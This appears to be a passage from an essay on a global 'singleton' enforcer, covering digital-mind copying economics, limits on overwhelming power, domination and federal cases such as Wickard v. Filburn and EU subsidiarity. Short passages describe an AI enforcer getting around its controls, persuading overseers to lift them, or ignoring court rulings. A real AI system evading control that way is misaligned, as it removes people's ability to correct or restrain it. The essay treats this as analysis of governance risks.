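Cheap copying could also lead to frequent deletion, because an owner could immediately replace an outdated mind with a copy of the latest version. Storing the old mind costs much less than running it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly in case the models have welfare.

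None of this requires a singleton. A country that made copies share a vote, or refused to pay benefits for them, would lose little output and might save money, so its rivals would gain no advantage by doing otherwise. Domestic politics is the more likely obstacle. According to *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, it is hard to imagine substantial protections for digital minds in today's political climate, but that could change rapidly, for example if AI systems began persuading people on a large scale.

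Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that minimum wages for ems (brain emulations) would raise the cost of labour and put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage, and that places quick to adopt em-friendly rules would soon dominate the world. Shulman (2010) writes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that if economies doubled every few weeks, a country with fewer scruples might become strong enough to disarm the others.

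How quickly a careful country falls behind depends on how much its rules slow its growth. If its economy doubles every 31 days and a careless rival's every 30, the rival will gain on it by a factor of only 1.7 over two years. If the rules slow the careful country's doubling time to 45 days, the factor will be about 280. Local protection could survive if it slowed growth only slightly, if the careful country started far ahead, or if growth soon reached physical limits. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is strong only where protecting hobbyists slows growth a great deal.

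### Hanson's more accepting view

Hanson expects much the same economy as Bostrom but is far less worried by it. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, ems reproduce by exact copying, earn near-subsistence wages and work most of the time. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task. But they live mainly in virtual reality, where poverty need not involve hunger or disease, and Hanson thinks most would be glad to exist. Humans live comfortably at the edges of this society, supported by their investments.

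Hanson points out that near-subsistence incomes were normal for most humans until a few centuries ago. A review on Econlib (2016) complains that such efforts to calm people's fears "consistently backfire". This history shows that people can value hard lives, but it is weak evidence that we should choose such lives for our successors when we could avoid them. Hanson's better argument is that an upload who makes copies prefers many poorer selves to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. However, he also expects lenders to seek out the people most willing to accept such lives, so their choices would be weak evidence of what most people want.

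Hanson opposes bans because, without a world government, some country would eventually develop uploads anyway, and by then cheaper computers would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. If politicians had to act, he would want them to tax copies and compensate those who lose out. He concedes that if we count each copy as a person, such a tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

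Some of the disagreement arises because Hanson and Bostrom consider different periods. Hanson's ems are close copies of human brains, with human feelings, and their era might last only a year or two of calendar time. He says it is especially hard to predict what happens once engineers can split and merge parts of minds. Bostrom's outsourcers belong to that later period. So a singleton could accept Hanson's view of the first ems and still need some control over what came next.

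### Property, guaranteed shares and waiting

If everyone respected property rights, humans and hobbyists could keep what they owned no matter how many workers there were. They would still lose unclaimed resources, especially in space, to whoever reached them first. Hanson doesn't expect ems to seize property, just as short people never rise up and kill tall people. Groups that live, trade and make friends together seldom split into opposing sides, and anyone who helped rob one minority might belong to the next one robbed.

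This is less reassuring if the majority consists of copies with the same aims. Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. A superorganism could save a worker's mind when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards, which Shulman thinks might multiply output several times over. A superorganism could also weigh the risks of war differently. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would only have to replace its lost copies, using computers built with what it had captured.

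In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that contracts and trade already provide most of the gains from cooperation. Ems could agree before they are created on how their lives would end. A single template would also adapt badly to many different jobs, and shared values tend to hold teams together better than nations. These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. But property rights could fail long before that if a single group became strong enough to ignore its local courts.

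Humans might instead bargain for a fixed share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. If the economy grew a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times today's world economy, but if it grew only a thousandfold, the human share would be a tenth of today's economy.

The bargain would be harder to keep once humans were a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it and would pass that wish on to the successors they design. Many people would object to engineering children's desires, though anyone who builds an AI has to give it some preferences. The arrangement would last only if nobody created so many minds without this wish that they could overturn it, so a guaranteed share might need rules about which minds people could make.

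Rival powers might enforce such rules by treaty. In Shulman's scheme, each power supplies copies of trusted minds to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program whose code everyone can check, sends out only short public messages, and regularly returns to an earlier saved state so that it cannot take secrets back to the rival powers. Any member can raise the alarm. The scheme would remove the fear of spies, one of the main obstacles to inspection. It would also produce something close to a singleton, as Shulman recognises.

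A singleton that allowed digital minds to be copied freely until something went wrong would have little time to act. A population that doubled every month would erase a thousandfold lead in ten months unless the singleton grew too. The singleton could wait more safely if it knew where the world's computers were, since nobody can run billions of new minds without hardware. But better software would weaken this check, as it weakens a cap on compute.

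## What a narrow mandate is worth when the enforcer has overwhelming power

A singleton that could switch off the world's computers to stop dangerous minds from multiplying could also switch off those of a bank, a newspaper or a hospital. Even if its mandate covered only dangerous minds, people who relied on other computers would want to know what kept it from switching those off, and they might behave differently because it could.

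### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to take

The same problem arises with property. A government has to be strong to stop theft and enforce contracts, and a government that strong can also take whatever it protects. Weingast (1995) argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that thriving markets therefore need political institutions that credibly commit the state to honour economic and political rights. A ruler's promise not to confiscate is credible only if he would lose something by breaking it.

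The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in a 1997 article where that loss might come from. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. He can rob one group and buy the other's support with part of the proceeds, but he falls if both resist. Each group is therefore safe only if the other would also resist an attack on it, and a constitution helps by giving both groups a shared definition of which acts count as attacks.

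This protection fails against a singleton that could defeat both groups together. Its subjects could agree that it had broken its constitution, but they could not punish it.

Self-interest might still restrain an enforcer with overwhelming power. The economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who takes everything, with one who settles down and takes a regular share because he wants another harvest next year. Suppose a ruler can collect 5 a year forever, or seize 60 now and nothing afterwards. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the steady income is worth 100 to him, so he leaves people their property. If he also has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, the income is worth only about 30, so he does better to seize the 60. By this reasoning, an unbeatable singleton has less reason to plunder than a dictator who might lose power.

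But Olson's bandit spares only what earns him money, so he has no financial reason to tolerate a religion he dislikes. A singleton funded by an endowment, as a minimal one might be to avoid taxing anyone, would have no financial stake in its subjects' prosperity.

### Scope and strength

In *State-Building*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) separates a state's scope from its strength, which people often confuse when they call a state big. Scope is the range of functions a state takes on, which he arranges along one axis using a World Bank list. Strength, the other axis, is the state's ability to make people follow its rules. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he sees the essence of a state as its capacity to coerce, ultimately by sending someone with a uniform and a gun, though he hopes that most states use subtler methods.

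On this chart a minimal singleton would have fewer functions than any existing state and more strength than all of them.

Strength also affects how easily an enforcer can change its scope, which matters more for a singleton than for an ordinary state. A weak government with three functions cannot take on a fourth just by deciding to. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl 2008) similarly distinguishes governments, which can extend their decisions to any area, from industry bodies, which write rules for their own sector and cannot move resources elsewhere. A minimal singleton would have a charter like an industry body's, but its freedom to expand would be closer to a government's.

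Besides its charter, an inability to govern well might hold the enforcer back. In *The Imperative of State-Building* (2004), Fukuyama points out that people know how to move money, staff and technology to a developing country, but that good public institutions also require habits of mind, which are harder to transfer. The American-led coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 defeated the Iraqi army within weeks, then struggled for years to provide security and electricity. An enforcer that could defeat any army might be just as bad at running schools, and might leave them alone for that reason.

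### Whether capability can be specialised

Threats can turn a narrow power into a general one, which makes it hard to create an enforcer that can stop weapons but cannot govern. An enforcer that had only missiles could threaten to destroy a government's power stations unless it changed its school curriculum. The government's own officials would make the change, so the enforcer would not need to know anything about schools.

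The Praetorian Guard had the narrow job of protecting the Roman emperor. In AD 193 its soldiers killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, a rich senator named Didius Julianus. They did not know how to administer an empire and did not try. Julianus lasted about nine weeks because armies on the frontiers marched on Rome to replace him, but a singleton would face no rival armies.

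Defensive tools are easier to specialise. An interceptor that destroys missiles in flight can do little damage to a city, and a sensor that detects only plutonium cannot read anyone's letters. An enforcer with only such tools would be fairly harmless but also limited, because at some point it would need the means to capture people who resist.

A tool can also become less specialised without any change to the tool or the mandate. Fifteen years ago, the power to disable advanced chips would have threatened a few laboratories and video game makers. As hospitals, banks and armies come to run on those chips, the same power gives its holder leverage over all of them.

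Internal security may be the hardest case. Bostrom lists surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control among the technologies that could help a singleton form, and thinks security technology might make one permanently stable by preventing challenges from within. A lie detector that could expose a traitor among the inspectors could also expose a dissident or an extramarital affair. So a singleton seems to need general tools for its most essential function, preserving its own supremacy.

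### What would make restraint credible

If the enforcer can't be made too weak to abuse its power, it might still be made dependent on others, such as soldiers who may refuse orders or suppliers who may stop deliveries. This would restore the threat that Weingast's ruler faced. But anyone who could stop an abuse could also stop legitimate enforcement, and a rival power could bribe them to do so.

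To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the enforcer can strike only if five independent officials all turn their keys. Each has a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a necessary strike. All five would go along with an abuse once in 100,000 times, but at least one would block a necessary strike about 23 per cent of the time. If any three keys are enough, the chance that a necessary strike is blocked drops to about 0.1 per cent, while the chance that an abuse is approved rises to nearly 1 per cent. Officials who work together, and perhaps fear the same people, will be less independent than this example assumes.

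The controls that hold the enforcer to its narrow mandate also have to work. An enforcer capable enough to defeat every rival might find a way around them, or persuade the people in charge of them to lift them.

Another method is to make powers expire. Héritier and Lehmkuhl mention that the European Parliament insisted on an expiry clause when the European Union sped up its rule-making for securities markets, so that the European Commission's powers would need renewal. An expiry date helps because the power ends if nobody acts, whereas repeal would need a majority willing to confront whoever holds the power. But the Commission stops when its powers lapse because courts and governments would otherwise ignore it, whereas a singleton would have to stop voluntarily.

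Even bodies without force can slip out of control. In the same collection of studies, Dirk Lehmkuhl found that the European Commission, which enforces competition law on behalf of the member states, had gained considerable autonomy from them. When governments tried to rein it in, it issued non-binding guidelines, which did not need their approval, and the European courts supported it. This happened among institutions that all had something to lose from an open quarrel.

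For a machine, the restraint would have to lie in its goals. If its designers could check that keeping to its mandate was one of its goals, and would remain one, nobody would need the power to punish it. This would be a better safeguard than any constitution has provided, since constitutions have to work with whoever holds office. Nobody can yet check the goals of an advanced AI system that reliably.

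### Obedience without orders

Even if all this succeeds and the enforcer never steps outside its mandate, it could still have a large effect on matters outside it. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the "rule of anticipated reactions". If one person can reward or punish another, the second will often guess what the first wants and do it without being told. An observer who counted only orders would miss this influence.

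The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf studied the same effect in negotiations. Even when ministries, firms or unions are free to bargain with one another, they bargain differently if a government could impose a solution when they fail to agree. They negotiate in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the power to settle a matter by legislation or executive order.

How much the threat of intervention affects behaviour depends on how likely the authority is to step in and how much that would hurt. If a new law would cost an industry 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the industry should be willing to spend up to 30 on a voluntary scheme that would prevent it. A singleton's penalties could be so severe that even a tiny chance of intervention would change behaviour. A town that saw a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 would give up a project worth 90 to avoid it, even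 if the singleton had never considered the town.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines self-regulation under the threat of legislation in the European paper and plastics industries. Plastics firms agreed to regulate themselves when the Commission threatened legislation, and paper firms did so when it threatened to make existing legislation stricter. Campaigns by pressure groups mattered only for PVC makers. After the firms made their promises, nobody monitored them closely or imposed penalties. The paper industry still did well because the market gave it strong reasons to recycle, but the plastics scheme achieved little.

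An advocate of a minimal singleton could welcome these findings. If the possibility of intervention is enough to make others reach agreements, a singleton could achieve a good deal while rarely acting. It would still have to check that people kept their agreements, which is more intrusive than intervening occasionally.

The shadow can also do damage. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) draws on interviews with 18 people about a failed attempt to agree on a standard container for transport within Europe. By 1997 firms that combine road and rail had settled on the basic design in a technical committee. It would hold up to 33 of the pallets that European warehouses use, compared with 25 in the comparable international container. In 2003 the Commission proposed making the design an official standard. Using it would still be voluntary, but the Commission hinted at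 further legislation and would not say what it would be. Rumours soon spread of tax incentives, and of a ban on all other containers after a few years.

Firms that had ignored the committee now hurried to join it, in case the standard became compulsory. Barge operators complained that many of their boats could carry only three of the wider containers abreast instead of four. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrower, which would have made it unable to carry the pallets it was designed for. The committee never held a vote, and the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2008.

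Meyer thinks the firms had managed to agree because they were few and wanted similar things. The Commission's hints raised the stakes and brought in everyone who wanted something else. He also doubts the common assumption that firms mainly want to avoid regulation, since some would have welcomed a law that favoured their own container.

These are a handful of cases from one continent, and the Commission is far from being a singleton. Its opponents could and did appeal to the Parliament and national governments. A singleton's subjects might have nobody to appeal to except the singleton, so more of them would try to win its favour. The container case suggests that vagueness would make this worse, because people lobbied over measures the Commission had never proposed.

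### A ban that moves a border

A singleton can also change the relations between its subjects by doing exactly what its mandate requires. Suppose two states, A and B, share an oil field worth 100. Both have nuclear weapons, neither dares to fight, and they split the oil 50–50. An enforcer whose only function is to abolish nuclear weapons then removes both arsenals. A has the larger army and would now have a 0.7 probability of winning a conventional war, which would cost each side 10.

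If they fought, A could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and B could expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. A will therefore fight if it gets less than 60, and B will fight if A takes more than 80, leaving B less than 20. Both prefer any division between those limits to war. If they share the savings from avoiding war equally, A gets 70.

The political scientist James Fearon used this kind of model in 1995 to ask why states ever fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Here the two states renegotiate a treaty without fighting, and B loses between 10 and 30 because of a rule that treats both states identically.

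How far a nuclear ban moves the division depends on the balance of conventional forces:

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Most B would concede | Does 50–50 survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 50 | 70 | Only just |
| 0.7 | 60 | 80 | No |
| 0.9 | 80 | 100 | No |

With these costs of war, the old split can survive only if A's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6. Higher costs widen this range. If fighting cost A 20, A would accept 50 even with a 0.7 chance of winning.

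B will foresee this and oppose the ban, like the Americans who wanted to keep the bomb in 1946 because of the size of the Soviet army. A could offer to pay B for disarming, but once B had disarmed, A would have a strong incentive to stop paying. B could rely on the offer only if the enforcer guaranteed it, and an agency set up to abolish nuclear weapons would then also have to supervise oil revenues.

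The enforcer could also ban conventional war, as Clark and Finletter wanted. That would protect the 50–50 split, but it would equally protect a 90–10 split that A had seized the week before the ban, unless the enforcer was also willing to decide who should have what.

The enforcer also cannot stay neutral by keeping quiet. Suppose it has no mandate over ordinary wars, but A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would dislike this one enough to restore the old split afterwards. A's expected gain from fighting is then 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 50, so the old split is just acceptable to A. If A is sure that the enforcer would do nothing, A will insist on at least 60. B's income therefore depends on what A expects the enforcer to do, even though the enforcer has never mentioned oil.

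The figures are invented, and real states seldom know their chances so precisely, but the argument doesn't depend on exact figures. Whenever weapons help determine who gets what, removing one kind of weapon helps whoever is stronger in the others.

### The kindly master

Influence of this sort may be no worse than what every large country exerts on its neighbours, but the philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that applies even to an enforcer with no influence. In *Republicanism* (1997), he rejects the view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. A slave's master may be kind and lazy and never give him an order, but Pettit says the master still dominates him because he could interfere whenever he liked.

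On this view, Bostrom's nearly undetectable enforcer would make its subjects unfree even if none of them noticed it. Its narrow mandate would secure their freedom no better than the master's good nature does, since either could change without the subjects having any say.

Pettit thinks power dominates when it is arbitrary, meaning that those who hold it don't have to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A state can therefore hold power without dominating its citizens, and Pettit wants a fairly active one. A tax that citizens have voted for, and can challenge in court, interferes with them without dominating them. A singleton with an elected assembly, open courts and a real chance for ordinary people to win against it might also avoid dominating them.

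People who win a court case against the enforcer still need it to obey the ruling. Ordinary governments usually obey, partly because their own police and officials would otherwise refuse to cooperate. If the enforcer is an institution made up of people, something similar could happen, and Pettit's test could be met. A machine that needs nobody's cooperation would still dominate people even while it obeyed the court, because it could stop obeying at any time. The court could meet Pettit's test only if the machine were built so that it could not ignore the rulings.

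The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom, think Pettit gives too much weight to the mere possibility of interference. They care about how probable interference is. Almost any large group of people could band together and rob their neighbours, but we do not consider the neighbours unfree if this is extremely unlikely. On Carter and Kramer's view, an enforcer with a one in a million chance of overstepping its mandate would hardly reduce anyone's freedom.

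Pettit has argued that a slave cannot make himself free by flattering his master, although flattery makes interference less likely. Carter and Kramer can accept this, since they would say that the slave cannot both be rude and be left in peace, which makes him less free by their standard too. The two sides therefore largely agree about an enforcer that leaves people alone because they are careful not to provoke it, but disagree about one that would leave them alone whatever they did.

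Outsiders would find it hard to tell these two enforcers apart. A singleton might go fifty years without closing a newspaper because it doesn't care what newspapers print, or because no editor has dared to print anything it might mind.

Pettit's argument also counts against the present world. A citizen of a small country without nuclear weapons is at the mercy of nine nuclear-armed governments that she can't vote out or take to court. A single enforcer that answered to her even slightly might dominate her less than the nine do together. But the nine restrain one another, and a small country can sometimes get one of them to protect it from the others.

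### What "leaving everything else alone" can still mean

A minimal singleton could literally keep its promise to stay within its mandate by giving no orders about anything else. Many parts of life would then be much as they would have been without it. Two villages with different marriage customs, for example, are not bargaining with each other under threat of war, and they have little reason to think an agency for stopping plagues has views on weddings. The promise means less for borders, trade, energy and scientific research, where people have more to gain from guessing what the enforcer wants and its bans change who can threaten whom.

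A singleton could reduce its influence outside its mandate by publishing a list of matters it would never consider, and by sticking to the list even when that was inconvenient. It could also compensate states like B, if the other states agreed on how much to pay. Hiding from its subjects would be a worse solution. People who did not know about the enforcer could not adapt to its wishes, so they would keep their independence of mind. But they also could not challenge it, and their ability to do so is the one thing that might stop it from dominating them.

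Publishing the list could also help people evade the singleton. If it promised never to look inside monasteries, anyone who wanted to build a forbidden weapon would know to build it in one. The singleton would therefore have to keep some right to inspect monasteries, and the monks would know they could be inspected.

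## Whether federal arrangements can protect diversity under a singleton

Federal constitutions already contain something like a published list of matters that the centre will leave alone. For more than two centuries, federations have tried to limit the central government to certain tasks while people in different states live differently. A constitution can list the centre's powers and leave everything else to the states. It can adopt subsidiarity, under which the higher level may act only where lower levels cannot do the job adequately. Or it can divide sovereignty into layers, so that people belong to several political units at once and none is supreme in everything.

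### Filburn's wheat

The United States Constitution lists the powers of Congress. One is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court long thought excluded farming and manufacturing. In 1918 it struck down a federal ban on sending the products of child labour across state lines, reasoning that the law's real aim was to regulate factories. The court changed course in 1937, during the Depression, when President Roosevelt was threatening to add judges to it.

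In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court then ruled that the commerce power covered even wheat a farmer grew for his own use. The government had set quotas for farms to keep wheat prices up. Roscoe Filburn, a farmer in Ohio, had a quota of 11.1 acres but sowed 23, harvested 239 bushels too many and owed a penalty of 117 dollars. He argued that the extra wheat never entered commerce because he used it on his own farm. The court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and that although one such farmer makes no difference to the price, all of them together affect it a lot.

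This reasoning removed most of the limit, because nearly anything affects trade if enough people do it. Finletter thought in 1948 that both constitutional amendments and the court's interpretations had enlarged the federal government. Three-quarters of the states must consent to an amendment, but five judges appointed by the federal government are enough to adopt an interpretation.

The court later set some limits on the commerce power. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) it struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns harm education and that poor education harms the economy, and the court answered that this reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. In 2000 it struck down a right for victims of gender-based violence to sue their attackers in federal court. In 2012 it held that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health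 insurance.

These defeats often did little to limit Congress. It passed the school gun ban again for guns that had crossed a state border, as nearly all have, and the court upheld the insurance requirement as a tax. In 2005 the court relied on Filburn's case to uphold a federal ban on home-grown cannabis, which two Californian patients were using with their state's permission.

About half of US states now allow recreational cannabis, although federal law still forbids it. The federal government cannot order state police to enforce its laws, and it has too few officers to arrest every grower. The states can differ partly because of this shortage, which would not limit a singleton that could monitor every grower.

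A singleton's court could argue much as the American court did. One amateur biologist with a home laboratory is hardly a threat, but a million might be, so the court could extend a power over engineered plagues to what people do in their own homes.

### Canada and the judges in London

Baratta writes in *The Politics of World Federation* that most federations tend towards unitary states, in which the centre holds all the power. Canada, however, mostly became less centralised. Its founders had watched the American Civil War and wanted a strong centre, and the constitution of 1867 gave the federal parliament power over "trade and commerce" without limiting it to trade between provinces. On paper, this was broader than the US Congress's power over commerce.

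Until 1949, Canada's final court of appeal was a committee of judges in London. In 1881 they ruled that the federal power over trade did not cover contracts within a single province, and in 1937 they struck down most of a package of federal social laws, including an unemployment insurance scheme. The federal government had to get the constitution amended before it could run such a scheme. Today the provinces and municipalities together spend more than the federal government does, and Quebec has its own civil law, language laws and system for selecting immigrants.

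The wording of an enumerated power matters less than who interprets it. The judges in London who interpreted Canada's constitution gained nothing when the Canadian government's powers grew, while American judges belonged to the government whose powers they were defining. A singleton could not copy Canada's arrangement, because an outside court that could overrule it would be the highest authority.

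Belgium also moved power downwards, changing from a unitary state in the 1960s to a federation whose regions now run most of their own affairs. In 2016 one of those regions, Wallonia, delayed a trade agreement between Canada and the European Union for about two weeks.

Baratta counts about thirty federations in history and eight failed attempts, including the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and the Mali Federation. Studying only the surviving federations may make the tendency to centralise look stronger than it is, because federations whose members broke away no longer exist. In a singleton, members could not break away, so only the tendency to centralise would remain.

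### Subsidiarity and the yellow card

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may use only the powers that its members have conferred on it. Where it shares a power with them, the principle of subsidiarity allows it to act only if the members cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU could achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. Its measures must also go no further than necessary.

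Since 2009, national parliaments have had a way of raising the alarm. Each has two votes and eight weeks to object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for police and criminal justice, the European Commission must reconsider. This is known as a yellow card. The Commission may still keep the proposal if it gives reasons. If objections to an ordinary law reach a majority, either the European Parliament or the member governments can stop it at once, but that has never happened. Parliaments showed three yellow cards in the procedure's first fifteen years:

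| Proposal | Votes against (votes needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on strikes that affect cross-border business, 2012 | 19 (18) | The Commission withdrew it but denied any breach |
| A European public prosecutor, 2013 | 18 (14) | The Commission kept it, and 20 countries set up the office in 2017 |
| Pay for workers sent abroad by their employers, 2016 | 22 (19) | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

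Even the one withdrawal is weak evidence that the procedure works, because the strike proposal needed every government's support and was unlikely to get it. The parliaments may have influenced other proposals informally, but the procedure has never forced the Commission to give way.

The EU's highest court has not annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity either. The rule that the EU has only the powers its member states confer on it has limited EU legislation more. In 2000 the court annulled a near-total ban on tobacco advertising because the EU had no power to pass it. As with the American gun law, the EU later passed a narrower version.

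Subsidiarity, the principle that a central authority should act only where its members cannot do the job adequately, would probably restrain a singleton least where the stakes were highest. If a single failure at any laboratory would be catastrophic, no member state could oversee its laboratories adequately, so the principle would let the singleton oversee all of them. Subsidiarity would work better for functions that tolerate some failures, since the singleton could let states try first.

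### Dividing power by level or by subject

In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1992) goes further than subsidiarity. He wants to disperse sovereignty vertically, so that people govern themselves through nested units such as the town, province, state and world, and none of them dominates the others. He thinks this would make war and severe poverty less likely and give people more say over global decisions. Patriotic feeling would also spread over several levels.

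Kant thought sovereignty was indivisible. Pogge (1997) argues in *Europa y una federación global* that this mistake left him to choose between a weak league of states and a dangerous world republic, and that the EU shows something in between is possible. But a world unit that could defeat every other unit would be dominant at least in force, so a singleton could adopt only part of Pogge's scheme. In *Federation*, Jean Cohen worries that larger polities tend towards rule by distant executives, and that a single global order, with nothing outside it, remains one undivided system even if its supporters deny it.

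Elisabeth Mann Borgese, the widow of the Chicago committee's secretary, wanted to divide power by subject instead of by territory. In typescripts from around 1970 for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in California, she proposed about five world communities, for the oceans, energy, communications, science and the resources of the land. Each would have its own constitution, and their areas would overlap. She called this "decentralized and 'minimalist'". Nations would gradually lose their armies but survive much as churches do, keeping the world's cultures varied.

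She thought overlapping membership would keep the peace, because opponents in one community would be partners in another. Communities could also disarm nations indirectly. Cloud seeding, for example, could water crops or serve as a weapon, and she thought only joint management of its peaceful uses could prevent the military ones. The American consultants of 1946 had reasoned similarly about uranium.

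The best test of her idea was ocean governance. She expected a simple ocean regime within five years, but states did not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea until 1982, and it took effect in 1994. In the International Progress Organization's *Maritime Order in the Global Era* (2026), Awni Behnam, a former UN official who worked with her, writes that responsibility for the sea is now scattered among many bodies that can monitor compliance with the rules but not enforce them. Shipowners can still register their ships in countries that don't police them.

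A functional community with real force would have solved that problem, but it would no longer have been an equal of the others. If the body for arms control could defeat the bodies for energy and science, it would be the singleton, and they would exist because it allowed them to. It would also often have reasons to interfere with them, because the bodies' responsibilities would overlap. A fusion reactor, for example, concerns energy, science and possibly weapons.

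### The final say on competence

In a federal arrangement, someone must decide which level of government a disputed matter belongs to. In the United States, a federal court has the final say. In Canada, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London had it for a long time. The EU has never fully settled who has it.

The EU's Court of Justice claims final authority over EU law, while Germany's constitutional court claims the right to reject EU acts that exceed the powers Germany has given the EU. In May 2020 the German court did this for the first time, ruling that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in approving a bond-buying programme by the European Central Bank. German politicians then reviewed and accepted the programme. The Commission began proceedings against Germany but dropped them in 2021 after the government gave assurances, though neither court gave up its claim.

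Thomas Hobbes and other theorists of sovereignty held that authority could not be divided in this way, because nobody can both have supreme authority and lack it. The German dispute suggests that authority can stay divided for decades if neither side can force the other, but under a singleton one side always could.

How much the singleton ends up controlling also depends on whether powers ever return from it. Suppose each matter outside its mandate has a 1 per cent chance every year of passing to the singleton through some ruling. If none return, the singleton will control about 39 per cent of those matters after 50 years and 87 per cent after 200. If each matter it gains also has a 1 per cent chance every year of returning, its share will never exceed half.

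Members of existing federations can regain powers from the centre in several ways. Voters can elect presidents who appoint different judges, as American voters did before the *Lopez* ruling. Members can also threaten to leave. In February 2016, before Britain's referendum on membership, the other EU governments offered a stronger "red card", under which national parliaments with more than 55 per cent of the votes could block a proposal unless the EU changed it to meet their concerns. The offer lapsed when Britain voted to leave. As a last resort, members can defy the centre because it may not win a fight. Under a singleton, members could no longer threaten to leave or fight, and if the singleton were a machine that held no elections, they could not vote for change either.

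Hong Kong's arrangement with China resembles a federal arrangement under a minimal singleton. When Britain returned the territory in 1997, Beijing took charge of defence and foreign affairs and promised to leave Hong Kong's capitalist system and way of life unchanged for fifty years. Beijing's listed powers were few, but a committee of China's national legislature had the final say on what Hong Kong's Basic Law meant. In 1999 the committee overrode Hong Kong's highest court on who had the right to live there. In 2020, after mass protests, it imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's own legislature. The territory still has its own currency, low taxes and commercial courts, but opposition parties have disbanded and a leading newspaper has closed.

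China's government is hardly minimal elsewhere, and a singleton might care much less about newspapers, but the case shows how easily a security power can grow when the centre interprets it. A singleton's constitution could instead leave a disputed matter with the members unless both the singleton's court and a separate court of the members assigned it to the centre. Members could then use a deadlock between the courts to hide a forbidden weapon, so the singleton would still need some emergency power to act before the courts agreed.

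### What could vary and what could not

Private law would survive most easily, because rules about marriage, inheritance and contracts rarely affect anyone's ability to build a weapon. Scotland has kept its own legal system since it joined England in 1707, and Louisiana's civil code still shows French and Spanish influence.

Economic systems could vary more than they do within existing federations. American states may not issue their own money or tax one another's goods, and EU countries need permission for many subsidies. Baratta notes that the EU centralised commerce while its members kept their armies. A singleton limited to security would do the reverse, so a socialist country could exist beside one with almost no taxes. But no country could run industries that make dangerous things, such as advanced chips or engineered microbes, entirely as it liked.

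Most cultural differences would survive for the same reason, but those that depend on weapons would not. In 1876 the Japanese government banned the samurai from wearing swords and ended their hereditary incomes. Thousands of people died in a rebellion the following year, and the samurai did not survive as a class. A society that prized military independence or unrestricted research would lose something central to its identity under a singleton, even if it kept its other customs.

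No society could leave the order or have national armed forces able to challenge the singleton, but regions could still leave their states. Pogge would let the people of almost any compact territory vote to join another political unit or, if there were enough of them, to form a new one. That would be safe for a singleton because the new unit would remain under the same rules on weapons.

Emigration is a harder case. If a government stopped its people from leaving, the singleton could respect that society's way of life or force it to open its borders. Respecting it would preserve a difference between societies, but would trap people who may not want to live that way. To protect them, the singleton would have to enforce a basic right in addition to its other functions.

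### Keeping societies different on purpose

If a good singleton deliberately kept its societies different, as Bostrom suggested, people in a badly run society could still emigrate or copy their neighbours.

Having more societies would also raise the chance of finding a good answer to a hard problem. If 20 societies work separately and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9 per cent. If trade and imitation have merged them into two, the chance is 51 per cent. The answer must then be able to spread, so the societies need to experiment independently but stay in contact.

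Keeping societies different could require a good deal of interference. Many languages are dying because parents want their children to speak a more useful one. To stop this, a singleton would have to pay for schools in small languages or restrict migration and media. Paying for schools is mild, but restricting migration would limit where people can live in order to preserve differences that others value.

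The singleton would also have to decide what each society's way of life was. British officials in colonial Nigeria partly invented the local order they were trying to preserve. They tried to govern through local rulers and customs, but the Igbo in the south-east mostly had no chiefs, so the officials appointed some. Many of the new chiefs were corrupt, and in 1929 thousands of women rose up against them and a rumoured new tax. Troops and police killed about fifty women.

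A more modest policy would protect the conditions in which differences arise. The singleton could let societies control their own schools and most of their laws. It could also make room for new societies and leave existing ones alone if they chose to become alike. This would interfere much less, but it would not guarantee the variety that Bostrom's idea needs.

A singleton could also vary its own rules. It might license laboratories in half the world and rely on insurance and surprise inspections in the other half, then let an independent body compare the results. The comparison could reveal mistakes in its rules that differences among its subjects would not fully reveal. But it could run such experiments only where a failure would stay small, because a germ that escaped from a laboratory in the laxer half could spread to the other.
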